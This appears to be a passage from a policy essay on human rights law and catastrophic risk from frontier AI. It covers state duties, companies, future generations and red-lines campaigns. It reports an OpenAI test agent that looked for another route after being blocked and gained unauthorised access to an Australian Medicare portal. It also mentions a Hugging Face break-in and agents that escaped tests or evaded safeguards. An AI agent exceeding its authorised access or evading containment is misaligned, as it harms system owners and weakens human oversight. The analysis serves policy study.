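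Druzin and colleagues also respond to critics who think precaution would do more harm than good. The law professor John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are speculative, so governments should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warn that precaution would slow innovation and economic growth. Some of these benefits could save lives. UNESCO's member states made a similar point when they encouraged governments to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life. A ban that delayed a cure would also have victims, and they would be as hard to identify as those of a future catastrophe.

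In reply, Druzin and colleagues draw on Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whom opponents of precaution often cite. Sunstein accepts that precaution has a place when a catastrophe is possible but nobody can estimate its probability. He wants governments to choose the cheapest effective measures, which does not require them to show that the benefits of acting exceed the costs.

This reply works well for testing and inspection, which would leave most of AI's benefits intact. It also exposes a weakness in McGinnis's advice to wait, since a government that waits without investigating may know little more in five years. The reply is less convincing for a general halt, which would give up large benefits. A halt in one country might also move the work elsewhere. On climate change, the ICJ paired the duty to prevent harm with a duty to cooperate because it observed that uncoordinated efforts by individual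 states may achieve little.

### A duty to supervise, but not a general duty to halt

The argument becomes much stronger if its second premise is more modest. Instead of claiming that frontier AI poses a foreseeable threat to life on a catastrophic scale, it could claim that there is credible evidence that it may. Few governments could dispute this after the events of 2026. The conclusion then has to be more modest too. By analogy with the rulings on waste, disasters and climate change, a state that hosts frontier developers should at least:

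- find out what systems they are building, and have someone test the most dangerous capabilities
- investigate serious incidents, including those in which nobody was hurt
- make safety rules for developers and supervise whether they follow them
- tell the public about serious risks, which Italy failed to do when it kept an informer's account of the dumping secret until 2013
- prepare for emergencies and consult other states about dangers that could cross borders
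- tighten the rules if the evidence gets worse

A government that took none of these steps would struggle to show due diligence. The risk of large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons would be enough to justify most of them, whatever the probability of extinction.

The argument does not establish a duty to halt frontier development in general. A state would have that duty only if it had good evidence of a grave danger and reason to believe that milder measures would not be enough. The closest treaty language is in the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, whose parties must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses. The clause does not require them to adopt a ban, and it covers the use of AI systems rather than their development.

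A duty to stop a particular training run is easier to imagine. Suppose a company's own tests supported the estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, no safeguard would reduce that risk, and the government knew this. The government could hardly rely on its discretion over which measures to take, because stopping the run would be the only effective one. But a government is unlikely to have such an estimate unless it has already required companies to assess the risk and report what they find.

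## Who is bound: states, companies and AI systems that act on their own

A duty to supervise frontier developers matters most in the United States and China, where companies build almost all the leading models. Human-rights law already binds states, but how much that helps depends on which duties these two countries have accepted and whether anyone can bring a complaint when a state ignores those duties.

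### What binds the United States and China

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (life, privacy) | Ratified in 1992, with a declaration that its main articles are not self-executing | Signed in 1998 but not ratified |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (health, work) | Signed in 1977 but not ratified | Ratified in 2001 |
| Individual complaints to UN treaty bodies | Not accepted under any treaty | Not accepted under any treaty |
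| Human Rights Council | Ended its participation in February 2025 and did not attend the scheduled review of its record that November | Member until 31 December 2026, when a second consecutive term ends and it must take a break |

The American declaration of 1992 means that people generally can't sue under the Covenant in a US court unless Congress passes a law that lets them. The Supreme Court also held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the US Constitution does not generally oblige the authorities to protect people from private violence. So the United States has accepted an international duty to protect life, but a resident who thought the government was neglecting that duty over frontier AI would struggle to find a judge or a UN committee to hear the case. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a regional body, could consider a petition, but the United States treats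 its findings as recommendations.

China has not accepted the duty to protect life under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, except in Hong Kong and Macau, where the covenant has applied since British and Portuguese rule. An argument that China must supervise a developer on the mainland would have to start from the right to health in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, or from customary law. Lawyers widely accept that customary law forbids states to kill people arbitrarily, but it is much less clear that it obliges them to supervise private companies whose products might kill.

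Other governments can't do much to enforce these duties either. The United States allows other states to bring complaints against it to the Human Rights Committee if they accept the same procedure, but governments are reluctant to use such procedures against each other. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

Rights law therefore legally binds the United States and China, but almost nobody can make them comply. It is far easier to enforce in Europe, which has fewer frontier developers. A new AI treaty would have a similar weakness, since either country could decline to join. Existing law has the modest advantage that the United States has already agreed to protect life, and China to protect health.

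### Duties to people in other countries

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires each state to secure rights for individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long held that a person must meet both conditions. On that reading, if an American company's model helped someone start an epidemic in Brazil, Brazilians there would have no claim against the United States under the covenant. The Human Rights Committee reads the conditions as alternatives and holds that a state also owes duties to people abroad who are within its power or effective control.

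The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which China has ratified, has no clause limiting a state's duties to people within its territory or jurisdiction, and it refers to international cooperation. The committee that monitors it concluded in 2017 that states should prevent companies they can control from infringing economic and social rights abroad. On paper, China may therefore have wider duties to people abroad than the United States accepts, though for different rights.

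"Power or effective control" works well for a prisoner in a foreign military base. It works badly for AI, because a state can allow a company to do great damage abroad without controlling any of the victims or the places where they live. Human rights bodies have developed two other tests that fit better:

- **Control over the source.** In a 2017 advisory opinion on the environment, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that people harmed across a border can come under the jurisdiction of the state where the harmful activity takes place, because that state controls the activity. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted a similar test for climate change in 2021.
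- **Foreseeable effects.** This is the test in the Human Rights Committee's general comment on the right to life.

In *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people in Portugal complained to the European Court of Human Rights that 33 states were doing too little about climate change. The court held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over them. The judges worried that finding jurisdiction for the other 32 would give states duties to people almost anywhere in the world. A state duty to everyone whom a frontier AI model might harm would be just as broad.

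The effects test can also be hard to satisfy. In *Yassin v. Canada* (2017), Palestinians complained to the Human Rights Committee about Canadian companies that were building homes in an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. The Committee accepted that a state may sometimes have to stop companies under its jurisdiction from impairing rights abroad. But it did not admit the complaint because it found the link between Canada's conduct and the harm too weak.

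For frontier AI, the link between a home state and harm abroad would be strongest where a company trains and runs an agent at home and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers in another country. The home state could have inspected the company and could still order it to shut the agent down. The link is weaker if the company publishes a model for anyone to download and someone abroad adapts it to do harm. The home state can't recall the copies, so any failure on its part would have to be in what it allowed before the release.

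A good practical reason to prefer control over the source is that the victims' own government can't inspect a foreign laboratory. If the laboratory's home state owes the victims nothing, nobody has a duty to prevent the harm where it begins. The best argument against this approach is that states consent to treaties on the understanding that they know roughly whom they will have to protect. The United States has consistently said that it did not agree to protect everyone.

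This dispute matters less than it seems for the largest disasters. An engineered pandemic would threaten Americans as well as Brazilians, so a government that took its duties to its own people seriously would already have to test dangerous models and supervise their makers. Those measures would also protect foreigners with little extra effort. The dispute matters more when the harm falls entirely abroad, as it did when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website.

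### What companies owe

Companies are not parties to the covenants. The closest thing they have to a global human rights standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, a company has a responsibility to respect human rights wherever it operates. It should look for the harm it causes or might cause, act on what it finds, check whether its actions worked and tell people what it did.

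This responsibility is not a treaty duty, so a company that ignores it breaks no international law. The Guiding Principles also don't oblige the company's home state to regulate its conduct abroad. According to their official commentary, human rights law generally neither requires nor forbids such regulation.

Domestic law therefore has to bind companies. France, for example, passed a law in 2017 that obliges its largest companies to publish and carry out plans to prevent serious human rights abuses, and allows victims to sue over failures. Without a comparable law at home, a frontier developer that adopts the Guiding Principles can drop them when a competitor gets ahead.

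### Harm that nobody told the system to cause

The usual legal questions get harder when no person chose the harmful act. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a September 2026 statement to the UK Parliament, Narayan (2026) described a pattern shared by several incidents that summer. In each, people gave an AI agent a task, usually with some rules or details about its environment, and left it to work for hours or days. The agent decided on its own how to do the task, and did things its operators had not anticipated.

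An AI agent has no duties under human rights law. It can't ratify a treaty or pay compensation, and punishing it would serve no useful purpose. Lawyers have to look for a person, company or state to hold responsible.

If a government runs the agent, the state is fairly clearly responsible for what the agent does. Under articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001, a state answers for its officials even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The same reasoning suggests that a state should answer for software that does an official's job and acts against its instructions.

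If a company runs an AI agent, the agent's acts are not normally acts of the state, but the state may still have failed in a duty of its own. The classic authority is *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), a judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about a student who disappeared. The court held that a state can be responsible for an act it did not commit if it failed to take due care to prevent the act or respond to it, even if nobody has identified the culprit. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI agent without deciding whether the agent had any intentions.

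The company's own liability depends on national law. In a negligence case, judges would ask what the company had done to test the agent, limit its access, monitor it and stop it.

Someone worried about catastrophic risk could object that this treats loss of control as ordinary negligence, which courts examine only after the damage is done. Compensation is worth little if the damage exceeds what the company owns. Negligence also depends on what a careful developer would have done. If nobody knows how to control a very capable system, a company could follow the best available practice and still cause a catastrophe for which no one is legally at fault.

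Defenders of rights law can reply that due diligence applies before harm occurs. The Human Rights Committee has made clear that a state can fail in its duty to protect the right to life before anyone dies. Due diligence also involves more than following industry practice. If nobody knows how to control a system, a careful company might keep it off the internet or delay building it.

Each incident also makes it harder for a company to claim surprise. Narayan cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. From late 2024 onwards, the cyber tasks that the best models could be relied on to finish got twice as long every five months. A company that knew this and did not strengthen its precautions would have a poor defence.

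I think the reply is right about what the duty contains, but it does not settle who would enforce it.

If nobody examines a developer's precautions until there is a victim, a preventive duty works much like liability for negligence. Inspectors, reporting rules and powers to stop a test would change that, but domestic law has to provide them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists liability and redress as one of ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI, alongside others such as enforceable containment, incident reporting and a "power to stop". A parliament that dealt only with liability would still leave precautions unexamined until someone was harmed.

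Lawmakers could also make developers pay for damage whether or not they were careful. The 1972 convention on damage by space objects is a precedent. It makes a state liable for harm on the ground regardless of fault. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over the country's north in 1978. A similar rule for frontier AI would make even a careful developer liable if its system escaped. But the rule would still apply only after the damage was done, and a company that would go bankrupt over a $100 billion claim has no extra financial reason to avoid a disaster ten times as large.

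### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The company had asked an agent to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

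The timing matters under both framings:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government cybersecurity staff notice the email | 84 |
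| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September in New York, the day the Security Council met on frontier AI, as the Center on International Cooperation noted.

#### As a human rights case

The obvious right at stake is privacy. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects it, along with the right to an effective remedy. If the agent had copied patients' records, those patients could reasonably expect someone to tell them, delete the copies, compensate them and make sure it didn't happen again.

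But OpenAI told the Australian government that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records or personal information. If that is correct, probably no one's privacy was violated, and without a violation the human rights case fails. Unpublished statistics can sometimes identify a person, such as the only patient in a small town with a rare disease, but there is no public evidence that this happened here.

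The state's duty to investigate is still relevant, because people whose data might have been at risk shouldn't have to rely on the company's word. Australia ordered a rapid review and published the recommendations, but Albanese cited national security for withholding the full report, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Outsiders therefore have little to check OpenAI's account against.

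If the agent that broke into the Australian portal had taken patients' records, the patients could have complained to the Human Rights Committee that Australia had protected the portal badly, because Australia accepts individual complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They would have had to try the Australian courts first. They could not have complained to the Committee about the United States, where OpenAI is based.

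A claim against OpenAI would have to rest on domestic law, where the lack of a human decision would also be a problem. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless. The patients would have to show that running such an agent with internet access was itself reckless. Criminal law raises similar doubts. When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

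#### As a warning sign

Someone using the catastrophic-risk framing would care much less about whether the data was personal. They would worry that the agent looked for another way to get its data after one agency's systems kept it out, and that OpenAI took weeks to find out. The company discovered the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review old test runs. People may well have been able to stop the agent, so the breach does not meet the full definition of loss of control, but that ability is of little use when nobody notices what the agent is doing.

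On this view, the right response is better containment during tests, monitoring while the agent is running, and fast incident reports that other developers and governments can learn from. OpenAI accepted much of this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would notify affected parties immediately, monitor the training of new models more closely and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

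The government's own nine-day delay is also a warning. A reporting duty achieves little if staff check the inbox for reports only once a day, because an agent that is still active could do a lot before anyone reads the report.

#### Which reports and penalties the law should require

Both framings support a duty to report, since victims can't seek a remedy for a breach they have never heard of. The framings differ on what should trigger that duty. Australia's data-breach scheme requires notice when a breach of personal information is likely to cause someone serious harm. The Medicare breach would not qualify if OpenAI's account is accurate. A reporting rule designed only around privacy would therefore not have covered an incident that safety researchers would want to know about.

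The rapid review went further and recommended that the government "consider" mandatory, time-limited reports covering "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents involving agents (recommendation 3, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). Such a rule would apply even if there were no victim. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review itself creates no new duty, and the government's planned AI safety legislation is not due until 2027.

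The government has said it wants a regulator that can penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly, even if nobody has been hurt. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model "engages in harmful conduct" if the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the act. The offence is close to the due diligence standard in human rights law but adds criminal penalties, and prosecutors could use it only after harmful conduct had occurred.

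The offence might have been hard to apply to the Medicare breach, since Albanese called the direct implications minor. A penalty for late reporting would have been simpler to impose, because a court would only need to compare the date OpenAI knew of the breach with the date it told the government. Australia could enforce such a penalty against companies that do business there, but it would need the cooperation of the company or of the United States to inspect the American laboratory where a company trains its agents.

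## Stating catastrophic risk as a matter of rights and future generations

Few of the people whom a frontier AI system might harm could take a government to court over it. But advocates can also use rights language to persuade governments to make rules they don't yet have. Some restate catastrophic risk in terms that the UN already accepts. They hope to win allies among people who distrust talk of extinction, and to gain a footing in law that already binds states. The strategy comes in three versions:

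- **Rights of people alive now.** An AI catastrophe would violate the right to life on a vast scale, so existing law already condemns it.
- **Rights or interests of future generations.** People living today owe something to those who will come after them, including protection from disasters.
- **Red lines.** A single list of prohibitions covers both present abuses, such as mass surveillance, and loss of control.

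### Negative rights as limits on AI systems

Druzin and colleagues used the right to life to argue that states must regulate AI. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, want rights to constrain the AI systems themselves. Negative rights protect people from interference, such as killing, torture or the loss of their property. Positive rights entitle people to something, such as health care. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave out positive rights because governments disagree more about them and because not every AI system needs to provide services such as pensions. They expect even authoritarian governments to accept negative rights, since no government wants dangerous AI within its borders.

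Under Bajgar and Horenovsky's test, an AI system's behaviour complies with human rights if a particular system of courts would judge that it does. The AI system would learn to predict that judgment before acting, partly from case law. The European Court of Human Rights alone has issued more than 60,000 judgments. Bajgar and Horenovsky tried the idea on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. When they described a plan to get more clicks by steering users towards conspiracy theories, the model answered that this would violate freedom of thought. They did not think GPT-3 could do this reliably.

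In a more capable system, the check would work roughly like this:

1. The system makes a plan for its task.
2. It estimates how likely the plan is to violate someone's rights, and how badly.
3. It converts the estimate into an expected penalty.
4. It drops the plan if the penalty is above a threshold. Otherwise it subtracts the penalty from the plan's expected reward, so that safer plans look better.

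The threshold would be extremely low but not zero, because almost every action carries some risk. So although the proposal starts from rights, it allows a small remaining risk, as risk regulation does.

The size of the penalty for a violation is

Penalty = R_max / p,

where R_max is the most reward the system could earn from its task. Bajgar and Horenovsky describe p as the probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula makes more sense if p is the chance of a violation at which the system should always refuse. Suppose the system can earn at most 100 points and should refuse any plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone. The penalty for a death is then 100,000 points. A plan with exactly that chance would lose 100 points on average, which cancels the largest possible gain. Penalties also rise with the harm, so several deaths cost more than one.

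The proposal covers only civilian systems. It would probably have ruled out the break-in at Hugging Face, which interfered with other people's property. It would be harder to apply to an agent that escapes a test environment but affects nothing outside it, because the escape violates nobody's rights. The proposal would rule out such an escape only if the agent foresaw that it might lead to harm later.

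For large catastrophes, the legal question is easier than getting an AI system to avoid causing them. Any court would find that an engineered pandemic violates the right to life. The system would have to predict that its plan might cause one, and then abandon the plan even if it served the system's task well. Bajgar and Horenovsky treat this restraint as a separate engineering problem and do not claim to have solved it.

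### The Declaration on Future Generations and the Maastricht Principles

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) as the second annex to the Pact for the Future. The legal experts Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues (2023) had already taken a much more demanding position in *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, arguing that future people are legally entitled to all human rights.

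| | Declaration on Future Generations | Maastricht Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopted it | Heads of state and government, September 2024 | Legal experts, including current and former members of UN treaty bodies, February 2023 |
| Legal weight | Soft law | None of its own; an expert reading of existing law |
| What future people have | "Needs and interests" | Individual and collective human rights |
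| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever wants to go ahead with a dangerous activity |
| AI | Not named | Named in a list of violations |
| Follow-up | A General Assembly review in the session that opens in September 2028 | A legal commentary of about 250 pages |

In the Declaration, leaders mostly promised to work on familiar problems such as poverty, discrimination, climate change and health. They also pledged to mitigate the risks of "new and emerging technologies" and to prepare for future global shocks. A government could cite either pledge in a debate about frontier AI, but the Declaration does not mention existential risk or loss of control.

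*The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, by Suárez Franco and Liebenberg, traces the experts' project back to 2017. The experts listed ways that states can violate the rights of future generations. Between surveillance technology and weapons of mass destruction, the list includes developing or using AI systems that threaten future people's full enjoyment of their rights. However, the list concerns what states do themselves, and private companies build most frontier AI, so a lawyer would have to rely on more general principles for companies. One requires states to regulate, and where appropriate prohibit, research that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk to future generations. The experts' examples of such research are genetic engineering and geo-engineering.

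It is unclear how much of this is already law. Liebenberg and colleagues say they are both clarifying existing law and developing it. They point out that no human rights treaty limits rights to people alive now, but this is weak evidence because the drafters may never have considered the question. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction, which is hard to apply to someone who will be born in 2150. The experts' rule on the burden of proof also goes further than the International Court of Justice was willing to go in 2010. Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues (2025) have since published the supporting legal argument in an academic journal, as *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*.

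### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, during the General Assembly's 80th session, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on robustly enforced international prohibitions on the most dangerous kinds of AI.

By July 2026, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations had signed. They included Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights; Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons; and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The campaign group PauseAI and Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds frontier models, also signed. The signatories warned of engineered pandemics and "systematic human rights violations" in the same sentence.

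The organizers gave ten examples of possible red lines but did not endorse any of them. Four show how the campaign combines present abuses with future dangers:

| Possible red line | Precedent the organizers cite |
|---|---|
| No social scoring or mass surveillance | UNESCO's Recommendation, which all 193 member states adopted |
| No AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons | An agreement between the American and Chinese presidents in 2024 |
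| No AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorization | A statement by Chinese and American scientists |
| No AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it | Guidelines from experts and civil society groups, 2018 |

The first two precedents come from governments and the other two from scientists and campaigners. Rights law and UN texts therefore support the campaign most strongly on surveillance, where states had already reached some agreement, and much less on loss of control, where it most needs support. The wording of the last two red lines still improves on resolution 78/265, in which the General Assembly asked states to stop *using* certain systems, because both would apply during development, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped.

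The organizers also suggested how governments could meet the deadline. The Scientific Panel could publish a brief on red lines that inspectors could verify, and the Global Dialogue could record an agreed list in July 2026. By the end of that year, the General Assembly could pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could start them.

### Can people who do not yet exist hold rights?

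Some critics object that people who don't exist can't have anything, including rights. The usual reply is that future people will have rights once they are born, and that actions taken today can later violate those rights. A man who buries a bomb with a 100-year timer wrongs the people it kills, even if none of them was alive when he buried it.

The non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named in 1984, is harder to answer. Suppose a government must choose in 2027 between strict and lax rules for frontier AI. Under the lax rules the economy grows faster, so people take different jobs, meet different partners and have children at different times. After a century, almost no one alive would also have been born under the strict rules. The lax rules eventually lead to an AI failure that leaves Ana, born in 2110, poor and under constant surveillance, though still glad to be alive.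 She can't complain that the strict rules would have given her a better life, because she would never have existed under them. If violating a person's rights means making that person worse off, the government did not violate Ana's rights.

One answer is that an act can violate a right without making anyone worse off. The philosopher James Woodward imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline still wronged him. Ana could likewise say that she has a right to privacy and the government knowingly helped to destroy it, whatever else its decision led to.

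World leaders avoided a legal commitment by writing "interests" instead of "rights" in the Declaration, but this doesn't solve the philosophical problem. If the choice did not make Ana worse off, it is hard to see how it damaged her interests either. Liebenberg and colleagues handle the problem better by treating each generation as a trustee of the Earth, because a trustee can fail by handing on a ruined world, no matter who inherits it.

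The problem also matters less if dangerous AI could arrive soon. Most of the people a catastrophe in the 2030s would kill are already alive, so advocates can rely on their right to life without mentioning future generations.

### The scale of extinction and suspicion of longtermism

An appeal to the rights of people alive now has a different weakness because it understates how bad extinction would be. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because extinction would also prevent everything that later generations might have done. A count of violations of the right to life leaves out that loss. In a world of 8 billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 8 billion, only about 1% more.

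Definitions of future generations make it hard to describe human extinction as a loss of their rights. Liebenberg and colleagues define future generations as those that do not yet exist "but will exist". If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, no later generation would exist, so on a literal reading no future person would have lost any rights. In the Declaration, leaders defined future generations as those who "will inherit this planet", which raises the same difficulty.

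This matters little for a prohibition, because eight billion deaths are reason enough to forbid something. Scale matters more when governments decide how much to spend on preventing a small chance of extinction rather than a larger chance of a lesser disaster. Bajgar and Horenovsky's penalties would partly reflect this difference, since they rise with the number of deaths, but they too would be based only on the deaths of people whose rights the courts recognize.

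Advocates who emphasize how many people could live in the future may provoke a different reaction. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its critics distrust the arithmetic. If 10 trillion people could live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 10 million lives on average, and a government could use that figure to excuse neglecting almost any injustice today. Some civil society groups already regard talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms.

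Liebenberg and colleagues accept part of the longtermist case because they consider it discrimination to value future lives less than present ones. But they also say states must remedy violations people are suffering now. Restrictions that protect future generations must not "impair or nullify" the rights of the living or place disproportionate burdens on disadvantaged groups. On this view, a government could not sacrifice anyone alive today, even for the sake of 10 trillion future people.

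That answers much of the suspicion, but it also makes scale matter less, since the number of future people is no longer decisive. The experts' principle on precaution restores some of scale's importance, because the burden of proof on those who want to proceed grows with the "scale, scope, and irremediability" of the threat. A company whose training run might end humanity would have to prove far more than one whose software might misjudge loan applications. Scale would still not determine whose rights a government may give up.

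### Agreement on words or on measures

Bajgar and Horenovsky hope that human rights can bring together people worried about present harms and those worried about future systems. They take up Stix and Maas's 2021 proposal for an "incompletely theorized agreement" between the two camps. In such an agreement, an idea that comes from Cass Sunstein, people agree on a practical result without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, a privacy campaigner and someone who fears loss of control over AI could both support giving inspectors access to AI laboratories, though they would want the inspectors to look for different things.

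The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* agree that there should be red lines, and largely on why, but they have not agreed on what the lines are. The organizers report that the same six subjects came up in every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The list is useful as an agenda, but governments that agree cyberattacks are a problem can still disagree about which models to ban.

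A narrower appeal from the same organizers attracted fewer signatories. On 24 September 2026, they and a third group published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, until it is safe. It also calls for an authority that could enforce safety requirements inside companies and for auditors who could publish their findings. Four days later, 22 organizations and nine individuals had signed it, whereas the Red Lines call had launched with more than 50 organizations and 200 individuals. This is what one would expect if specific measures divide a coalition, though the comparison is rough because the organizers may have put less work into collecting signatures the second time.

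*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also drew broad support, with endorsements from teachers' and actors' unions, Christian groups and AI safety campaigners. A few human rights organizations may be willing to go further than calling for red lines. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* publicized a demand to halt frontier AI altogether.

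Vague agreement can still be a first step. In 1985, governments signed a convention to protect the ozone layer that did not limit any chemicals. Two years later they added limits in the Montreal Protocol, which the Red Lines organizers cite as a model. But those governments had specific chemicals to limit, and scientists had found the ozone hole over Antarctica between the two agreements. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, welcomed leaders' calls for coordination on AI but said the urgency required "practical solutions" (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, September 2026).

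### Changed texts and collected signatures

Signatures show that the strategy attracts allies, but drafts are better evidence of whether it changes what states agree to. The Declaration on Future Generations is a good test because the diplomats who led the negotiations put rights language in the first version. The table compares the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) and *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* with the final text.

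| Subject | March 2024 draft | Second revision | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity | Future generations have "rights" to thrive | They should have the "opportunity" to thrive | Same as the second revision |
| Health | States guarantee the rights of future generations to health | States protect the right of future generations to health | States protect a general right to health, for the well-being of present and future generations |
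| Partnerships with companies and others | To fulfil the "needs, interests and rights" of future generations | To safeguard their "needs and interests" | Same as the second revision |
| A special envoy for future generations | One option is to encourage the Secretary-General to appoint one | One option is to request it | States "take note" of the proposal |

By September 2024, states had removed every passage that gave future generations rights of their own. They had also dropped the first draft's remark that today's challenges are "more foreseeable than in the past". That remark could have been useful to lawyers, since a state's duty to prevent harm depends on whether it could foresee the harm. The drafts do not show who wanted these changes or why. None of the three versions mentions AI, so the negotiations show how states reacted to rights for future people, but not how they would have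 reacted to a passage about losing control of AI.

The red lines campaign has had more success with UN officials than with UN texts. Türk asked governments that host AI companies to agree on common limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). But as of early December 2026, weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments have not agreed on any general set of red lines. In November, Guterres asked them to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if they do as he asks, they could miss the campaign's deadline by almost 11 months.

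Governments have gone further outside formal UN negotiations than within them. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal that 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*). The leaders called for mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). By 24 September, AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government as supporters. In Paris on 9 November, governments and AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*).

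It is hard to credit rights language with either result. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders praised AI's potential before warning of serious risks to "safety and security" and pointing to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. The incidents of that summer explain their concern at least as well as rights language does. The campaign's proposal for a General Assembly resolution would be a better test of the strategy, because states would have to decide whether to keep loss of control in the text alongside surveillance and children's safety.

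## Objections from the Global South and civil society to existential-risk talk

The red lines campaign needs allies among people who work on surveillance, labour or the environment, many of whom distrust talk of extinction. Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Critics often combine four complaints that rest on different facts and need different responses.

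| Objection | What has to be true | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk talk distracts from present harm | Officials have limited time and money, talk of extinction uses some of it up, and people whom AI already hurts lose out | Rebalance agendas and budgets |
| It serves the companies that raise it | AI companies are behind many of the warnings and gain investment, influence or lighter rules from them | Discount what companies say about their own products |
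| It could justify keeping AI from poorer countries | Governments would respond by limiting access to chips, models or knowledge, mostly at the expense of countries that have little of them | Aim controls at developers, and help others get access |
| It reflects the priorities of a few rich countries | A small group chose which risks to discuss, and a wider group would have chosen differently | Give more countries a part in the decision |

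Someone could accept any one of these four objections and reject the rest. Even if all four were right, frontier AI could still be dangerous, because the objections concern where the warnings come from and what effects they have, not whether they are true.

### Academic origins

In May 2023, AI scientists and company chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soon afterwards, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how societies assess risk, quotes and disputes their editorial. Also in 2023, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* for focusing on the real harm AI causes instead of "end-of-humanity hype".

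In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the race to build AI that outperforms people to a group of overlapping movements, including longtermism, with roots in 20th-century eugenics. They argued that people who promise utopia from AI and people who warn of extinction share many assumptions.
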